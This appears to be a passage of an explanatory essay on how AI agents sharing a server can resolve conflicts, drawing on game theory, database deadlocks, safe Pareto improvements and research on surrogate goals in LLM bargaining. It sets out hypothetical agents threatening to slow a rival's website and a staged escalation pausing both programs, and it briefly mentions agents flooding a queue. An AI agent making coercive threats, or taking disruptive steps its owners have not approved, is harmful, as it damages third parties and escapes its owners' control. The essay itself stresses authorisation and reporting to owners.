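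The best-known real examples of one side making the first concession are also hard to interpret. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't, and a test ban treaty followed within two months. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev matched many of them eight days later. But Kennedy's announcement came after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and Bush's came while the Soviet Union was falling apart, so both Soviet leaders may have been looking for an excuse to cut back anyway.

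GRIT is little use to an agent that always gives way, since it has already conceded everything the other side wants.

### Leaving

An agent that can't improve a relationship may be able to end it. In 2004 Athena Aktipis modeled a rule called Walk Away, under which an agent leaves any partner that doesn't cooperate. Cooperators who meet stay together, while exploiters keep losing their partners and spend more time alone, so cooperation can spread without punishment. Her 2011 paper *Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* found that leaving uncooperative groups can have the same effect.

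Leaving takes time, though, and the other side's offence may have been an accident. Suppose the shop runs its heavy backup in the daytime once, with 20 days left on the contract. If this was a mistake, the laboratory will earn 3 points a day by staying, or 60 in all. If the shop plans to do it every day, the laboratory will earn only 1 point a day by staying, or 20 in all. Moving to another server takes five days, during which the laboratory earns nothing. It then earns 3 points a day for the remaining 15 days, or 45 in all. The laboratory should leave only if the chance of a mistake is below 62.5%. If moving takes ten days, it should leave only if that chance is below 25%.

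Later simulations also found that Walk Away did worse when mistakes were more common or possible partners were scarcer. When cooperators who left after a defection competed only against cooperators who always stayed, the second group regularly did better.

Agents can also partly withdraw from an interaction by dividing up what they share. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together, the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents worked on the same files and got few of their changes accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents mostly kept to their own files, and most of their changes were accepted. The drawback was that they hardly worked together.

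Sometimes nobody can leave. Neighbouring countries can't move apart, and a laboratory whose only copy of its data is on the server can't leave before Friday. Leaving can also harm someone else. If the laboratory's program also makes backups for the school that shares its disk, the school's records will be unprotected once the laboratory leaves. An agent should tell its owner about such effects and let the owner decide, since the contract is the owner's.

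### Asking somebody with authority

Referral to a person takes time, and the harm from the delay depends on what the agents do while they wait. If the server company takes eight hours to answer and the agents keep colliding, each side ends up about 2.7 points worse off than with an even split. If they split the memory evenly until the answer comes, they avoid that loss.

The arrangement in place while the company decides also affects how the parties behave. If the laboratory is giving way when it refers the dispute, the shop keeps getting 5 points a day until the company decides. If the shop expects the company to order an even split, it gains 2 points from each day of delay, so it has a reason to dispute every fact and ask for more time. An even split from the moment of referral would remove that reason, but it would also reward an agent that gets less than half, perhaps for good reason,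 and refers a baseless complaint. A small deposit, which the agent forfeits if the company finds the complaint baseless, would discourage this.

An arbiter who always splits the difference encourages the parties to exaggerate. Suppose the shop asks for 40 of the 64 gigabytes and the laboratory offers it 24. The shop gets the midpoint, 32. If it asks for 60 instead, it gets 42.

Major League Baseball uses a different rule for salary disputes, in which the arbitrators must choose one side's figure. Suppose an arbiter on the server privately thinks that 34 gigabytes is right for the shop, and the laboratory offers 24. If the shop requests 40, it gets 40, because that is closer to 34 than the laboratory's offer is, but if it requests 60, it gets only 24. This rule discourages extreme demands, but it can still impose a poor result, because the arbiter can't choose 34 unless one side proposes it.

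Arbiters can also run out of time. If a hundred agents each refer one dispute a day, and each dispute takes ten minutes to settle, a person would need almost 17 hours to settle them all. That person may soon start approving whatever the first agent asks for. Another AI agent could handle routine cases. Anthropic used one to decide whether the software flaws reported by 45 other agents were real and new, but that is easier than deciding whose work matters more.

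### How does a database break a deadlock?

Databases force breakdowns on purpose all the time, and users rarely notice. A transaction is a group of changes that a database makes either completely or not at all. Suppose one transaction moves money from Ana's account to Ben's, while another moves money from Ben's to Ana's. The first locks Ana's account and waits for Ben's, and the second locks Ben's account and waits for Ana's. Neither will ever finish. This is a deadlock, and many databases resolve it in four steps:

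1. The database keeps track of which transaction is waiting for which. A loop in these records means a deadlock. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, looks for one by default after a transaction has waited a second for a lock.
2. It chooses one transaction to abort, often the one that has changed the least.
3. It rolls that transaction back by discarding its changes or restoring the old values, then releases its locks.
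4. The other transaction finishes, and the program that sent the aborted one can try again.

The same transaction could be forced to restart every time. Some systems prevent this by favoring the older transaction and letting a restarted one keep its original start time, so that it eventually becomes the oldest. Age plays the role of the outside fact that players in a game of Chicken need to settle who gives way.

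Restarting can cause another problem if both sides try again at the same moment. Early Ethernet networks, in which computers shared one cable, used random waiting to avoid this. After a first collision, each computer randomly waited 0 or 1 time slots, so two computers had a 50% chance of colliding again. After a second collision they chose from four waiting times, and after a third from eight, which cut the chance to 25% and then 12.5%. The chance that two computers would still be colliding after three retries was 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.125, or about 1.6%.

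Anthropic's agents that flooded a queue with 30 requests a second could have used the same method. It works only if every participant follows it. A computer that always waited 0 slots would never go second, while a rival that followed the method would wait longer after each collision.

A database can abort a transaction freely because it can undo the damage. If a failed attempt wipes the laboratory's disk, the laboratory needs a settlement chance above 75%, and a bolder threat doesn't protect the disk if the threat fails. If failure leads only to a short outage and a full restoration, the breakdown might be worth 1.8 points, compared with 2 for the status quo. The laboratory would then gain 4 points from a settlement or lose 0.2 from a breakdown, so it would need a settlement chance of only about 5%.

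Rollback can't undo everything. A database can restore an account balance but can't unsend an email, and restoring the server's settings won't bring back customers who bought elsewhere during the outage. The database also has an advantage over the lab agent because it has authority over both transactions and the one it aborts can't retaliate.

### Replacing the collision with something harmless

The owners could also agree beforehand that if their agents end up in conflict, a harmless outcome will replace the harmful one. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, mentions single combat as an imperfect historical precedent.

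Ordinary agreements can fail because each side expects to win. If the shop expects 5 points from holding, it will see an even split as a loss. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and no side worse off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter how the sides would have played without it, so they don't have to agree about who would have won.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce the idea with two countries that both want a desert. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it. If both send armies, they fight a war with a payoff of −3 for each. The governments can instead tell their commissions to send only unarmed leaders, but to choose as if rival claims were as bad as war. The commissions should then make the same choices as before, but the actual payoff when both claim the desert improves from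 −3 to 1.

On the server, each agent could secretly write "hold" or "give way" and then reveal its choice. The agents would then act on their choices as usual, unless both wrote "hold", in which case they would split the memory evenly. The table shows what each owner would get, with the shop first.

| | Lab agent writes "give way" | Lab agent writes "hold" |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop agent writes "give way"** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
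| **Shop agent writes "hold"** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 (the agents must treat it as −5, −5) |

Before the change, agents that each held one day in four collided on 6.25% of days and averaged 2.5 points. The change gives each side 8 more points on those days, which raises the average to 3. But if the shop agent always holds and the lab agent always gives way, they never collide and the change has no effect, because a safe Pareto improvement makes conflict less harmful but doesn't make an unfair arrangement fairer.

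The agents must also keep treating an outcome as harmful when it no longer harms anyone. If the shop agent values both agents holding at 3, it will always hold, because holding then gives it a higher payoff whatever the lab agent does. A lab agent that still values that outcome at −5 will give way and get 1. The laboratory therefore needs proof of how the shop agent makes its choices.

A financial contract could keep the −5 real for the two owners without wasting anything. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, propose selling a promise of payment to an outsider. On the server it would work like this:

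- If both agents write "hold", the owners split the memory evenly, which is worth 6 points in total, and pay the outsider 16. That leaves them with −10 between them, the same as after a real collision.
- The outsider expects this on 6.25% of days, so the promise is worth 0.0625 × 16 = 1 point a day.
- The owners sell it for that price and get half a point each, whatever their agents do. Their averages rise from 2.5 to 3.

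The outsider profits when the agents collide, so it must have no way to influence them. The agents also shouldn't see the price before they choose, since it would show how likely the outsider thinks a collision is. The owners must be able to pay 8 points each if the agents collide.

### Surrogate goals

One side can try something similar without the other's agreement by using a surrogate goal. This is an extra goal that an owner gives an agent so that threats will target something harmless.

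Suppose the laboratory threatens ten times to spend 2 points on a useless job that would slow the shop's website and lose the shop 10 points. The shop agent gives in six times, and the laboratory carries out the other four threats, so the shop loses 40 points. Now suppose the shop tells its agent to treat the laboratory destroying 2 points' worth of its own computing credit as exactly as bad as a slow website. The laboratory can threaten to do that instead, which would use up the same 2 points and be just as likely to make the agent give in. If it does, the four threats it carries out do the shop no harm.

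The shop still gives in six times. Baumann (2017) acknowledges in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that the method prevents only the harm from threats that fail.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could behave this way. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. A plain instruction to care about burned money worked poorly. Additional training worked much better, and so did a procedure with three separate requests. In the first, a model checked whether a message contained a threat to burn money. In the second, it rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one. In the third, it answered the rewritten message without knowing the original threat was harmless.

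The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn for other reasons, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for the trained models. The experiment used older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, whose only options were to give in or refuse, and it didn't include a threatener who had to decide whether to believe them.

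### Will the other side believe it, and which improvement do they choose?

A threatener will aim at the surrogate goal only if it believes the agent cares about it. If the shop agent secretly ignores threats to burn credit, the laboratory should keep threatening the website. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises such as not using a certain action. The other side can detect a breach by watching the game, which is easier than checking an agent's motives, but detecting a breach afterwards helps only if the agent that broke the promise then loses something.

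A surrogate goal can also weaken the bargaining position of the side that adopts it. *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that this happens if the threatener finds the surrogate threat more attractive to carry out than the original one. The shop can try to make the two equally attractive, but the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that the threatener may be the only one who knows how much it would lose by carrying out each threat.

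An agent may also demand more if a collision would be harmless, just as insurance can make people careless. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that other agents will take part only if the agent doesn't raise its demands in this way. One precaution is to give the agent its surrogate goal before it decides what to demand, so that it has something at stake in that decision.

The two sides may then disagree about which improvement to adopt. After two holds, the server could give both agents 32 gigabytes, or it could give the shop 40. The first option would give each owner 3 points, and the second would give the shop 5 and the laboratory 1. Both options beat −5 each, but the shop prefers the second and the laboratory the first, so the old dispute may start again. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that one side can accept whatever improvement the other asks for, as long as no further improvement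 is possible. Even on the shop's terms, the laboratory would get 1 point after a collision instead of −5.

Agents that can read each other's programs may be able to bargain as they otherwise would and, if they fail to agree, replace the conflict with a better outcome. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study programs that attempt this in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, each agent prefers to take part under certain assumptions, and ends up no worse off than if it had conceded everything. The assumptions are demanding, because each side must be able to check how the other's program would have behaved in different circumstances, and must not expect the other to exploit its willingness to take part.

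Payments create a similar difficulty. In tests on randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made safe improvements larger and more common, but it also tended to make agreeing on one harder.

In some conflicts, part of the reward comes from the danger. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that drivers in a real game of Chicken win admiration for risking their lives, which they would not get for writing "hold" on a piece of paper.

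### What kind of escalation is left?

Suppose the lab agent has explained its needs, made a concession and asked both owners for help, and the shop agent still takes 40 gigabytes every day. The laboratory can't leave, and the shop won't agree to a harmless substitute. An escalation may now be justified if it meets five conditions, most of which also weaken the threat.

| Condition | Theoretical support | Effect on the threat |
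|---|---|---|
| Announced | In the dial game, the others stop punishing a holdout only if they expect it to last | The other side can prepare, for instance by locking the settings file |
| Limited | In Schelling's calculation, a risk just above the other side's limit does better than certain disaster | A step below that limit gives the other side no reason to concede |
| Reversible | The break-even rule requires a smaller chance of settlement when a breakdown does less harm | The other side will accept a higher risk of breakdown |
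| Authorised | A follower in a race will take any gamble if its score ignores how badly it loses | The other side may hope that the owner will cancel the step |
| With a stated way back | Agents accept a stick-and-carrot penalty only because something better follows | Makes conceding more attractive, but may encourage the other side to do the bare minimum |

The loss of pressure can be large. The shop's critical risk is 20% when the laboratory asks for an even split and a breakdown is worth −5 to the shop. If automatic restoration raises the value of a breakdown to 1, the critical risk becomes (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1), or 50%.

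A time limit has a similar effect. Suppose 20 days remain and the lab agent announces that it will hold for a fixed number of days, *n*, and then go back to giving way. The shop gets 60 points if it accepts an even split at once. If it waits out the step, it gets −5 points a day for *n* days and 5 a day for the rest, or 100 − 10*n* in total, so it has a reason to concede only if *n* is more than 4. A well-informed shop agent won't give way to a one-day step, and the lab loses 30 points if a five-day step fails.

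A short escalation can still work by giving the shop agent information. If the shop agent doubted that the laboratory needed the memory, a day's refusal shows that the laboratory is willing to lose 6 points over it. Limited escalation is therefore most useful in a dispute that rests on a misunderstanding, and least useful against an opponent that already understands the situation and likes the present arrangement.

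The lab agent might propose a 30-minute pause of both programs at 3 a.m. The server company and both owners approve it in advance, and the company copies everything on the disk. The lab agent gives the shop agent a day's notice and explains that the pause will end as soon as the file shows an even split. After 30 minutes, the server automatically restores the old settings and restarts both programs, whatever the agents have done. If the shop agent still hasn't changed its position, the lab agent reports this to the owners and doesn't extend the pause.
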